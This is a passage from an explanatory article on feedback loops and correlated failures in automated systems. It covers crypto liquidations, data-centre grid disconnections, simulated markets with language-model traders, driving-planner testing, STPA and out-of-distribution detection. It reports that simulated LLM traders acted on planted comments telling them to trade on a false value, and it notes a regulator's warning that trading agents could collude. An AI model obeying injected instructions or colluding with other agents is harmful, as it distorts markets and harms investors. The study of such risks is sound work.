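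Suppose a customer had deposited 100,000 USDe for a bet that required $80,000 of collateral, and the bet itself had lost nothing. At Binance's lowest price, the deposit was worth about $66,000, so the software would close the bet. At the price on other exchanges, it was worth more than $90,000, and the bet would have stayed open. The software acted consistently, since an exchange has good reason to close a bet that lacks collateral, but it relied on a misleading price. Liquidations then put more assets up for sale on Binance, which pushed its prices down further.

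The Defiant's *The Ultimate 10/10 Crash Autopsy* blames this pricing method and notes that USDe itself was still working. Holders could exchange the token for its backing, and they redeemed more than $2 billion within 24 hours. The law firm Seward & Kissel suggests that averaging prices from several exchanges might have changed the outcome.

It probably would have for many Binance customers, but not for the market as a whole. Cointelegraph's *Exclusively obtained orderbook data reveals details about USDE crash* attributes $346 million of the liquidations to USDe, $169 million to WBETH and $77 million to BNSOL. These total $592 million, or about 3% of the $19 billion. Other estimates go up to $1 billion, still only about 5%.

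The order of events also counts against Binance's prices as the main cause. Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet* dates Trump's post to 20:50 UTC. Bitcoin and ether reached their lows between 21:20 and 21:42, while USDe was only beginning to slip on Binance, and USDe hit bottom after 21:42. According to CoinGecko, exchanges liquidated $3.21 billion in a single minute at 21:15. (CoinGecko also claims that about 70% of the liquidations, or $6.93 billion, fell between 20:50 and 21:30, but $6.93 billion is only 36% of $19 billion.)

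Binance blamed sharp market movements and a surge of users for its customers' difficulties. Its co-founders said the core trading system and the connections for trading programs had kept working and only parts of the user interface had lagged, according to a report on the website of MEXC, another exchange. But The Defiant says Binance restricted those connections, which left some traders unable to cancel orders or add collateral. A timeline in Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained* lists slow transfers between customers' accounts from 21:18 until shortly after 21:51. With faster transfers, traders might have saved their positions, or bought cheap USDe, which would have narrowed the price gap.

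CoinGecko reports that Star Xu, who runs the rival exchange OKX, accused Binance of "irresponsible marketing campaigns" that had promoted USDe and turned an ordinary fall into a disaster. Xu had a commercial interest in blaming Binance, and his charge looks exaggerated because only a small share of liquidations was linked to USDe.

Binance already knew about the weakness. It had planned to change its pricing on 14 October, four days after the crash, and then did so by adding prices from outside sources. ForkLog reports that some traders suspect attackers deliberately sold $90 million of USDe while the weakness remained. The timing is suggestive, but a panic would also have made people sell USDe, and nobody has proved an attack.

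### Speed, reversibility and losses

Of the three central systems, only Zillow's is known to have used a learned model. Some of the trading firms active in 2010 and 2025 may also have used learned models, but the volume rule and the collateral formula were enough to create the loops.

| | Flash crash | Zillow Offers | Crypto liquidations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading figure | Trading volume | Forecast resale price | Token prices on one exchange |
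| Learned model | No | Yes, in part | No |
| Speed | About half an hour | Months | About an hour at its worst |
| What could be undone | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | Zillow could resell the homes, at a loss | Binance could repay customers for its own pricing |
| Who lost | Investors who sold at low prices | Zillow's shareholders and staff | Customers who had borrowed to bet |

Zillow's loop was the slowest, giving its managers weeks to think, but they couldn't cancel thousands of signed contracts as easily as a trader withdraws an order. They planned to cut a quarter of the company's more than 6,400 jobs. Some homeowners gained from the mistake because Zillow had paid them more than their houses would later sell for.

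After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, so an investor who had sold a share at 59% below that price did not get it back. Binance paid $283 million to customers whose collateral tokens it had wrongly marked down, according to The Defiant. Most people caught in the wider fall had no such claim. Binance also drew $188 million from a fund that covers losses on liquidated bets, Yellow reports. By Monday bitcoin was trading near $115,000 again, but the recovery did not help those whose positions an exchange had closed on Friday night.

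## When many systems respond alike

Closing one customer's bet on bitcoin barely moves the price. The liquidations of October 2025 did so much damage because one fall in prices led exchanges to close a great many bets within minutes. A company that tests only its own system can easily miss this danger, because it depends on how many other systems respond in the same way.

### Adding up small gains

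Suppose several investment funds use programs that sell a certain share by a fixed rule when its price falls. For every dollar the price falls, each program sells enough to push it down another 10 cents, so each contributes 0.1 to the loop gain. The programs respond to the same price and push it in the same direction, so their contributions add up. With $n$ programs the loop gain is $0.1n$, and as long as this is below 1, feedback multiplies the first fall by $1/(1 - 0.1n)$.

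| Programs | Loop gain | What follows a fall of one dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | The total fall is 1.11 dollars |
| 5 | 0.5 | The total fall is 2 dollars |
| 9 | 0.9 | The total fall is 10 dollars |
| 10 | 1 | The price falls by another dollar in every round |
| 11 | 1.1 | Each fall is 10% larger than the one before |

The first fund to install the program could test it and correctly conclude that it adds only 11 cents to a one-dollar fall. The eleventh fund could run the same test and get the same result, because the test leaves out the other ten funds. No single program is at fault, and removing any two of the eleven would bring the gain back to 0.9.

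The contributions add up only if the programs respond in the same direction and at about the same time. If three of the eleven bought when the price fell, each would contribute −0.1, and the total would be 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the funds spread their sales over a week, other investors would have time to step in. So a market with many programs can be stable if they differ enough, while a few large programs that behave alike can make it unstable.

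### Shared models, data, rules and triggers

Systems can respond alike for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

| What the systems share | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Several banks use one learned model, which misreads the same document at each bank | Different models |
| Data | Different models receive the same faulty price | Independent sources |
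| A rule | Several firms sell whenever a price drops by 5% | Different thresholds |
| A trigger | One event reaches systems with different models and rules at the same moment | Staggered responses |

In the flash crash of 2010, many firms stopped buying because of a shared trigger. The same violent price movements set off risk limits that the firms had chosen separately. Binance's customers relied on shared data, because the exchange valued all their collateral at its own prices.

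Learned models can also overlap less visibly, through their training data. If two companies train their models on the same records, both models may have the same gap in coverage, and an input that falls in that gap will be unfamiliar to both. Buying from two suppliers wouldn't help much in that case.

### The Virginia grid disturbance of July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand suddenly left the electricity grid in Virginia. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* explains why. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets reliability standards for the grid.)

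A lightning arrester, which protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230 kV transmission line and caused a permanent short circuit. The grid's protection disconnected the line and then automatically tried to reconnect it, as it would after a temporary fault. It tried three times at each end of the line. The short circuit was still there each time, and the voltage in the area dipped to between 25% and 40% of its normal level.

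| Dip | Seconds after the first dip | Duration (milliseconds) | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | The arrester fails |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | Both ends of the line reconnect |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | One end reconnects |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | The other end reconnects |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | The first end tries again |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | The other end tries again |

Data centres have backup power systems that take over instantly when the voltage dips. Many of these systems use batteries and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centres also counted the dips. Typically, three within a minute switched the site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. In one incident, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid at that moment and didn't return for hours.

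This logic was a count and a time limit that engineers had set, not something learned, and it worked as they intended. In effect, the software treated three dips as a sign of an unreliable grid, and moving to backup power is a sensible response to one. But the three dips had come from one broken line that the grid's own protection was handling correctly.

The mistake would have had little effect on the grid if only one site had made it. NERC puts a typical centralised backup unit at 2 to 5 MW, so the demand lost at the third dip was equal to that of roughly 250 to 630 such units. When they all disconnected, power stations were suddenly generating more than customers were using, and the grid's frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz. It took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7% above normal, and operators switched off equipment that supports the voltage to bring it down.

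NERC said neither rise was dangerous. It was concerned that planners had prepared the grid to suddenly lose large power stations but not to lose so much demand, and that data centres were growing quickly. Sites that all reconnected at once could cause a second disturbance, though this didn't happen in 2024.

In the 2024 disturbance, the data centres responded to the same trigger under the same rule, but there was apparently little feedback between them. The line's attempts to reconnect caused the later voltage dips, which would have happened even if no data centre had disconnected. A larger event on 22 July 2026 did involve feedback. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reports that another line failure caused data centres using 2,970 MW to disconnect. This raised the voltage, which caused a further 1,099 MW to disconnect.

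The second wave was 0.37 times the size of the first. If more waves had followed, each smaller by the same factor, the total would have reached about 4,700 MW, but the disconnections ended with the second wave. The ratio is only a rough guide to the loop gain because protection equipment acts at thresholds, so a slightly higher voltage might have disconnected many more sites or none. PJM's preliminary figures are also slightly inconsistent, since the two waves add up to 4,069 MW but its estimate of the total is about 3,800 MW, almost 4% of its demand at the time. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes.

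Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that no individual setting was wrong. Companies had copied reference designs from one campus to the next, and sites with the same design disconnected at the same time. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu, however, called the data centres too sensitive to voltage. Both views can be right, because a setting that is reasonable for one building can be too sensitive when many buildings in a region share it.

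Six days before the 2026 event, the US energy regulator ordered NERC to propose enforceable standards for such sites by the end of that year. PJM expects that the rules on which dips a data centre must tolerate will follow in 2027.

### Experiments with AI traders

In the Virginia case, investigators could ask the data centres' owners what their equipment did. Few investors let language models trade yet, so it is harder to know how the models would behave if many did. Researchers have therefore put the models into simulated markets.

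In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models from Anthropic, Meta and Amazon a trading task that other economists had given to 32 finance professionals, and averaged the models' results. Each participant receives a private hint about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little and can see how earlier participants traded. A participant who ignores the hint and follows the others is herding.

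The models followed their private hints in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They based 0% to 9% of their decisions on other people's actions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. When they did, they tended to trade against the crowd. The models relied too much on their hints, since earlier trades also contain information. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making the most profitable decision, the models gave more weight to other trades but still tended not to herd.

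In one variation, Hansen and Lee labelled the hints with colours. The models did well when green meant that a high value was likely and red meant that a low one was. When the colours were swapped, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions stated what each colour meant. The models had presumably learned the usual meanings from human writing. Most language models learn from similar text, so many of them could make this kind of mistake together.

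### When forecasts move the price

In Hansen and Lee's experiment, the question was whether each trader would use its own information. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied a market in which traders' expectations directly set the price. They tested 15 language models from five providers, with six agents in each market and 50 rounds. In every round, each agent forecast the next price, and the current price followed from the average forecast:

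$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{average forecast} + 3}{1.05}$$

The 3 is the asset's dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. An asset that pays 3 a year for ever is worth 60 at that rate. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is (60 + 3) / 1.05, which is also 60.

This market has the same structure as the eleven selling programs. If one agent raises its forecast by 1, the price rises by about 0.16, and if all six do so, it rises by about 0.95. When every agent forecasts the latest price, a deviation from 60 therefore shrinks by about 5% a round. But if every agent expects the deviation to grow by 10%, the loop gain is 1.1 times 0.95, or about 1.05, and the price moves further from 60 each round until something stops it.

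Agents that always forecast 60 would hold the price down. With three of them in the market, the other three would have to forecast a deviation from 60 more than 2.1 times the latest one to push the gain above 1. In markets of identical agents, some advanced models settled on 60, while others produced bubbles much like those of human participants. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three rounds.

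Mixed markets were less predictable. With the same set-up, some runs settled near 60 and others had repeated bubbles, sometimes even when only a minority of the agents came from models that formed bubbles by themselves. The advanced models had stopped forecasting 60 and begun to follow the trend. This made sense under the payment scheme, which paid an agent nothing in a round if its forecast was off by more than 7. Once the others had driven the price to 200, an agent that forecast 60 earned nothing. Following the trend earned it more but also raised the loop gain.

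### Does greater capability make models more alike?

In the preprint *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) at MIT and Harvard examined how similar language models' trading decisions are. They gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied recent price movements, analysts' opinions, and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. They worked out how much of each model's trading the gap explained, then compared the part it didn't explain across models.

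If the remainders were unrelated, they would cancel out in a large market, because one model would buy too much while another bought too little. If they are related, some of the error stays however many models take part. For $N$ agents whose remainders have variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average remainder is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2$$

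Only the first term shrinks as $N$ grows. In the experiment, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Eight unrelated models would have reduced the variance to 0.0026. By this formula, eight models with the measured correlation reduce it only to about 0.011, and adding thousands more would not bring it below 0.010.

Pairs of more capable models had more similar remainders, whether general capability was measured by an academic test or by a rating based on people's preferences. Whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference, so using several suppliers might help less than one would hope.

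The finding is interesting but rests on little data. Seven models make 21 pairs, but each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent evidence. Part of the pattern could also have a less worrying explanation. If weaker models answer more erratically, their remainders will contain more noise and correlate less, even if all the models share the same underlying tendencies. Some of the similarity may also be justified, because the remainder includes reasonable reactions to price trends and analysts' opinions.

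Ross, So and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. Their similarity did no harm here because they all pushed the price toward the true value.

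In another version, every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that believed the comments would estimate it at about 92 to 96. Selling at a price of 100 was consistent with that estimate, but the agent should have bought. With only language models in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price the right way fell from 100% to 68% for a Gemini model, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

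So the effect of similarity depended on whether the shared information was true. That conclusion seems solid within the simulation, but the comments included an instruction, and part of the failure may be that the models followed it. The experiment is weaker evidence that capability itself is dangerous. Each market contained copies of a single model, so the experiment couldn't show what happens when different models become more alike.

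### Runs on a simulated fund

Another simulation suggests that the way AI systems learn can be enough to make them respond alike. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article in the European Central Bank's research bulletin, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had AI investors decide whether to withdraw their money from a mutual fund. If too many withdraw, the fund can fail and those who stay lose out.

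Some of the investors used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each action and updates it after each result. These investors all withdrew their money, even when the fund was healthy enough to survive. Withdrawing brought a small, certain payment, while staying occasionally brought nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default lowered the score for staying. An investor that has switched to withdrawing gets no more results from staying, which would usually have paid more, so a few defaults can make the switch permanent. Anand and colleagues link the excessive withdrawals to this risk of default in *Ex Machina*, the working paper behind the article.

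The language models never left a healthy fund. But when the fund's condition was middling, identical models with identical instructions predicted the others' choices differently, so some stayed and some left. Economic theory gives no single answer in such cases, because the best choice is whichever one everyone else makes. Giving each model a slightly different private estimate of the fund's health made their decisions more alike, because the estimate provided a basis for choosing one option over the other. The same estimates had no effect on the Q-learning investors.

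### Why the results conflict

The experiments measured different things.

| Experiment | What each agent decided | What the agents knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | How to trade after seeing others trade | A private hint each | Less herding than among professionals |
| Saxena and colleagues | What price to forecast | The same price history | Stable prices or bubbles, depending on the mix |
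| Ross, So and colleagues | How much to buy or sell | The same commentary | Better prices with accurate information, worse with false |
| Anand and colleagues | Whether to leave a fund | The same facts, or slightly different estimates | Q-learning investors all left, while language models varied |

Hansen and Lee's reassuring result is compatible with the failure that Ross, So and colleagues found. If a thousand programs each rely on their own reading of the same false report, they will all sell, even though none is copying the others and so none is herding in Hansen and Lee's sense. Relying on one's own information protects a market only if that information differs from everyone else's. Hansen and Lee say explicitly that they did not study what happens when many firms use the same models.

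The choice of agents matters too. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) used 20 identical copies of one model in each market, so it couldn't reveal the instability that Saxena and colleagues found in mixed markets. Greater capability doesn't have a consistent effect. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), the smallest of three models produced the most efficient market. When information was accurate in the simulation by Ross, So and colleagues, the least capable of their three models also kept the price closest to the true value, because it placed larger orders when it saw a gap between the two.

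None of these experiments can show how likely a crash is in a real market. That would require estimating the real loop gain, which depends on how much money the models control and how far their orders move prices. In a simulation, researchers choose both. Ross, So and colleagues also included no well-informed human traders, who might have bought the underpriced asset and limited the damage. But their agents couldn't borrow, and forced sales by borrowers drove the liquidations of October 2025. These simplifications could therefore make the results look either too alarming or too mild.

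### The Bank of England's assessment

In April 2025, the Bank of England described in its *Financial Stability in Focus* how firms with advanced AI trading strategies might take increasingly similar positions and then act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. Its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, returned to the subject on 19 November 2026.

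According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), the use of AI agents in systemically important functions still appeared limited, but the committee judged that agents acting exactly as their users intended could together be destabilising. One of its concerns was consumers' agents moving deposits. If a million savers each had an agent that looked for the best interest rate, each transfer might benefit the saver, but a bank could lose deposits in an hour that would otherwise have taken weeks to leave. The committee wanted safeguards to keep pace as firms and consumers give agents more authority.

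Trading firms seem to be cautious so far. In her speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), a member of the committee, cites evidence that firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but adds that this could change quickly. Her colleague Jonathan Hall has warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

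These statements concern agents that carry out chains of actions by themselves. Limited use of such agents doesn't mean that people make most trading decisions, because other kinds of learned models are much more common in trading. Anand and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms based on machine learning account for 60% to 70% of share trading in the United States and other major markets. That may be too high, because estimates of this size often include programs with fixed rules.

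The Bank of England is also helping to build a better test through *Project Logos* (2026), a joint project with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The project aims to create a simulated market in which language models manage portfolios, so that central banks can study how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints. Breeden says this work can also explore remedies, including market-wide stops for AI trading. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had announced no findings.

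Logos will compare the language models with asset managers that follow fixed rules. The four main experiments above mostly compared the models with people, random traders or other learning systems, so they can't show whether a market's responses would become more or less alike if language models replaced today's rule-based programs.

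## Testing the loop and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers usually test a learned model on recorded data. They hold back some records during training, then measure how far the model's answers are from what happened. This is a reasonable test for a model that only makes predictions. It doesn't show how a model in an automated response loop would handle the results of its own actions, because the recording stays the same whatever the model does. For example, a model that would have steered a car into a ditch still receives the next image from a car in the middle of the road.

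### Recorded data and closed loops

The closest comparisons come from research on self-driving cars. An open-loop test runs the software on a recording, while in a closed-loop test, usually run in a simulator, the software's actions determine what it measures next. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) tests several planners, the programs that choose a car's path, both ways in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely the planned path matches the human driver's over eight seconds. In the closed-loop test, the planner drives for 15 seconds and loses points for faults such as causing a collision, leaving the road or making no progress. Both scores go up to 100.

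| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, other traffic replayed | Closed loop, other traffic reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (handwritten rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules that simulate 15 options) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open, a small neural network, had the best open-loop score of any planner, although its only inputs were the car's recent motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other vehicles. In one scene it was already extrapolating its own errors after half a second, and it eventually left the road. IDM, a set of rules more than twenty years old, stayed on the road in the same scene but lost open-loop points for choosing a different lane from the human driver, although the difference did no harm. Scoring the planners against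 the recorded drive therefore failed to reveal PDM-Open's growing error.

The score for the human driver's recorded path dropped to 80 when the other cars could react, presumably because the path couldn't adjust to traffic that behaved differently than it had during the recording.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that IDM may have an unfair advantage because the reacting traffic follows similar rules. But IDM did almost as well with replayed traffic, so this can't explain much of its lead. PlanCNN, a learned planner, came close to IDM, so the scores don't show that learned planners are bad drivers in general.

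Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested 82 versions of a learned driving model on 36 simulated routes. They wanted an error measure on recorded data that would predict how well each version drove. Two measures that earlier researchers had designed for this purpose had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with driving performance, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. Giving more weight to errors on inputs where the model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, and measuring uncertainty by the disagreement among several models raised it to 0.80. All 82 versions shared one basic design, so the figures may not hold for comparisons between different designs.

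Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* They examined a newer open-loop score based on collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress, rather than distance from the human's path. Its ranking of eight driving systems had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop ranking. Eight systems is a small sample, and one of them, SafeDrive, came third in the open-loop test but fifth in closed loop, where its caution led to penalties for driving too slowly. Aich and colleagues also tried a score of this type and found it less predictive than their own. Engineers can therefore use recorded data to help decide which models to test in closed loop, but they still need to run the closed-loop test.

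Stock-ordering software has a similar problem for a different reason. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (Chin, Cheng and Gunawan, 2026) compared 38 methods of forecasting demand for spare parts, some learned and some not, on 20,330 real orders. The more accurate methods tended to fill fewer orders completely, with a rank correlation of −0.555. An order counted as filled only if every part was available, so methods that forecast too much demand in quiet months filled more orders because they left more parts in stock. The test replayed past demand, so customer feedback played no role in this mismatch between the accuracy measure and the aim of filling orders.

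That measure of service ignores the cost of extra stock. Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs*, included costs in a simulation of truck parts. They found that two learned methods with the same average error, 0.43, led to total costs of 820,000 and 750,000. An older statistical method had a higher average error, 0.52, and the lowest total cost, 740,000.

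### STPA on the can line

The value of a closed-loop test depends on which situations it includes. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), based on Leveson's accident model, is a method for identifying the situations to include. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use it on real projects.

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) uses a spacecraft to illustrate an accident in which no part broke. The spacecraft's software followed fixed rules. Its legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors on them registered a touchdown. The software then switched off the engines, which would have been right on the ground, but the craft was still 40 metres up, according to slides hosted by INCOSE, an association of systems engineers.

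STPA has four steps. Here they are for the beverage plant, which may have used a learned label reader or fixed rules.

The first step is to name the losses and the hazards, the system states that can lead to those losses. One loss would be money spent on cans that nobody buys. The matching hazard is that the plant keeps producing when the warehouse already holds enough.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. The label reader sends its readings to the stock record, the ordering rule reads the record, and the filling line carries out the order. A human planner supervises the process and can stop it. The drawing should also show what information reaches the planner. If the planner sees only the same stock record, a false count will mislead both the planner and the software.

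The third step takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA has four headings for this:

| Way of being unsafe | Example for a production order |
|---|---|
| The command is missing when needed | Shops run out and no order goes out |
| The command causes a hazard | An order goes out while the warehouse is full |
| The timing is wrong | The software uses figures two days old and corrects the same shortage three times |
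| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The line keeps filling cans after stock reaches the target |

The fourth step is to work backwards from each entry to its possible causes. The software might order cans while the warehouse is full because the reader misread a label, somebody forgot to add a product code, a failed data feed left a zero in the record, or the rule turns an error message into an order. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds cases in which the controller issues the right command but the equipment doesn't carry it out. For example, the software might cancel an order, but the cancellation never reaches the factory.

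The analysts use these causes to write safety requirements. One requirement could block all orders when the warehouse is full, as calculated from deliveries minus sales. This would have prevented the surplus even if nobody had predicted a snowman on the label. STPA is useful against unfamiliar inputs because the analysts need to imagine only the false belief, which many different inputs can produce.

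*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and Barrett and colleagues point out that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. STPA considers worst cases, so it doesn't estimate how often each would happen. It is also harder to apply to a learned controller. *RL-STPA* (2026) notes that the steps map clearly onto the parts of a traditional system but need reinterpreting for a trained network. If one network turns a camera image directly into a steering angle, analysts have no written belief to trace.

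### Simulation, shadow mode and staged release

In a simulator, engineers can inject the faults they identified using STPA, such as a frozen sensor, sales figures delayed by two days, some pallets counted twice or an unknown label on every can. They can also measure the loop gain by adding 1,000 surplus cans and checking the surplus a day later. If it has grown to 1,200, they should not release the software.

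This test covers only the faults that testers choose to inject. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS, for example, left out the sensor failure. The simulator can also differ from the real equipment in important ways, as the simulator for the German factory's heating network did.

The next option is shadow mode, in which the model receives live data and engineers log its decisions without carrying them out. This exposes the model to inputs that nobody thought to simulate. If the beverage plant had run its software this way through December, the log would have shown absurd orders for holiday cans, but the warehouse's stock would have stayed normal.

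A shadow test is an open-loop test on fresh data, so it can't reveal feedback. It can also make a good system look bad. Suppose the software requests 500 more cans and the planner, who is still in charge, orders none. The next day the cans are still missing, so the software requests 500 again. After a week the log shows requests for 3,500 cans, although the software would have requested only 500 if its first order had gone through.

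In a staged release, the system acts for real but on a small scale, perhaps in one warehouse out of a hundred or within narrow limits, and the company expands the system's role if nothing goes wrong. ENEOS introduced its controller in stages. Of these tests, only a staged release includes feedback from real equipment.

A small trial can still miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as the combined effect of many selling programs. It can also miss rare inputs. Suppose a company makes a million decisions a day and 100 of them involve unfamiliar inputs. If those inputs are spread evenly, a trial with 1% of the decisions should include about one a day. But if all 100 come from a new label in one region, a trial elsewhere will include none of them. A trial that ends in October will also miss Christmas labels.

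### Detecting unfamiliar inputs in use

Since no test covers everything, engineers also try to recognise unfamiliar inputs as they arrive. A model's confidence score is not a reliable way to spot them, because it can stay high even for inputs very different from the training data. Most detectors compute a separate score for each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

| Method | What it examines | Score | Typical threshold | What it assumes |
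|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Features of the input | Distance from the training data | A level that 99% of ordinary inputs stay below | The features reflect whatever has changed |
| Reconstruction | The whole input | Difference between the input and a rebuilt copy | The same | The network rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly |
| Disagreement | Predictions of several models | Spread of the predictions | The same | The models don't share a mistake |
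| Independent check | The model's output and a second measurement | Gap between the two | A few times the normal measurement error | The two sources don't fail together |

A sensible distance has to take account of how features vary together. Suppose engineers describe each label photograph by its brightness $x$ and contrast $y$, both in standard deviations from the average. In the training photographs the two have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.9, so bright pictures usually have high contrast. The Mahalanobis distance $d$, a standard choice, is then

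$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

A photograph 2 standard deviations above average in both brightness and contrast has a distance of about 2.1. One that is 2 standard deviations above average in brightness and 2 below in contrast has a distance of 8.9, although neither value is unusual alone. The method can therefore detect an unfamiliar combination of familiar features, but it will miss a snowman that changes neither brightness nor contrast.

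In reconstruction, a neural network compresses each input into a few numbers and rebuilds the input from them. After training on ordinary labels, it should rebuild those well and unfamiliar ones badly. This can fail if an unfamiliar label is simpler than the training labels, since a plain white label may be easy to rebuild.

Disagreement among models, which counted against a setting in Trane's buildings, can also trigger an alarm. On an ordinary day, five models might forecast sales between 1,380 and 1,420 cans. At 42 °C, which none of them has data for, the forecasts might range from 900 to 2,600. Aich and colleagues predicted driving quality better when they used disagreement, which is indirect evidence that it picks out the inputs that matter. But models with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer, as Trane's did about the number of pumps.

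An independent check tests whether the system's estimate is correct, rather than whether its input is unfamiliar. A warehouse could compare the label reader's count with a figure calculated from deliveries and sales. If the errors in the count and the calculated figure normally have standard deviations of 200 and 300 cans, and are unrelated, the gap between the two has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200^2 + 300^2}$, or about 360. An alarm set at three times that, roughly 1,080 cans, would rarely sound by chance. If the label reader failed to recognise 90,000 arriving cans a day, the alarm would sound on the first day. However, many systems lack the second source of information that this check needs.

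### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a method for choosing a threshold with a mathematical guarantee, and it works with any of these scores. Engineers take $n$ ordinary examples that they didn't use for training, compute their scores and sort them from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

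where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 examples and a rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. A new ordinary input is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the order, and only 10 of those are above the 990th score, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

The argument holds only if the new input and the 999 examples are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. A loop can easily violate this condition because demand changes with the seasons, cameras get dirty, and the system's own actions alter what it measures next. The 1% is also an average over possible sets of examples, so a particular set may give a somewhat higher rate.

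The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it but detect unfamiliar inputs no better than chance. Engineers use the same procedure to put margins around forecasts, and there too the guarantee doesn't hold for a day unlike those in the examples.

### A detector for a particle accelerator

*Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) combines distance and reconstruction in a detector that decides which of two controllers runs a particle accelerator. The study was done entirely in simulation. One controller is a network trained by reinforcement learning, which sets the strengths of 22 magnets to keep the beam narrow. The other uses extremum seeking, a method that varies the settings slightly and moves them in whatever direction improves the measured beam.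 It needs no model of the accelerator, but it can be slow with 22 magnets and may stop at a mediocre result.

The detector is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an input into a distribution of possible codes and learns to rebuild the input from them. Each input consists of 16,000 numbers that describe the beam's width and slope in two directions at 4,000 points, and the network compresses these to three numbers. It learned from 680,000 simulated beam profiles. If the squared Mahalanobis distance of the three numbers from the centre of the training data exceeds a threshold, extremum seeking takes over, starting from the learned controller's last recommendation.

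The magnets had never moved during training, so the researchers created an unfamiliar situation by gradually moving one of them by up to a metre. The detector received no information about the magnet's position, yet both the distance and the reconstruction error rose as the beam became uneven. Ordinary profiles mostly had distances of roughly 2 to 4, while profiles with the magnet far out of place had distances of about 5 to 6.

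These results show that a sign of the fault appears in the beam itself, but not how well the switch works. The paper gives no numerical threshold, detection rate or false-alarm rate, and it leaves testing the complete closed loop to future work. These figures can't be worked out from the published ranges, because it is unclear whether the ranges refer to the distance or its square. If ordinary profiles followed the bell-shaped distribution that the method assumes, about 17% would have a squared distance above 5, so a threshold there would cause frequent false alarms. An unsquared distance above 5 would occur only about once in 65,000 profiles, but then most ordinary profiles should lie below 2, which doesn't match the reported range. Engineers would have to set the threshold by counting alarms on real profiles.

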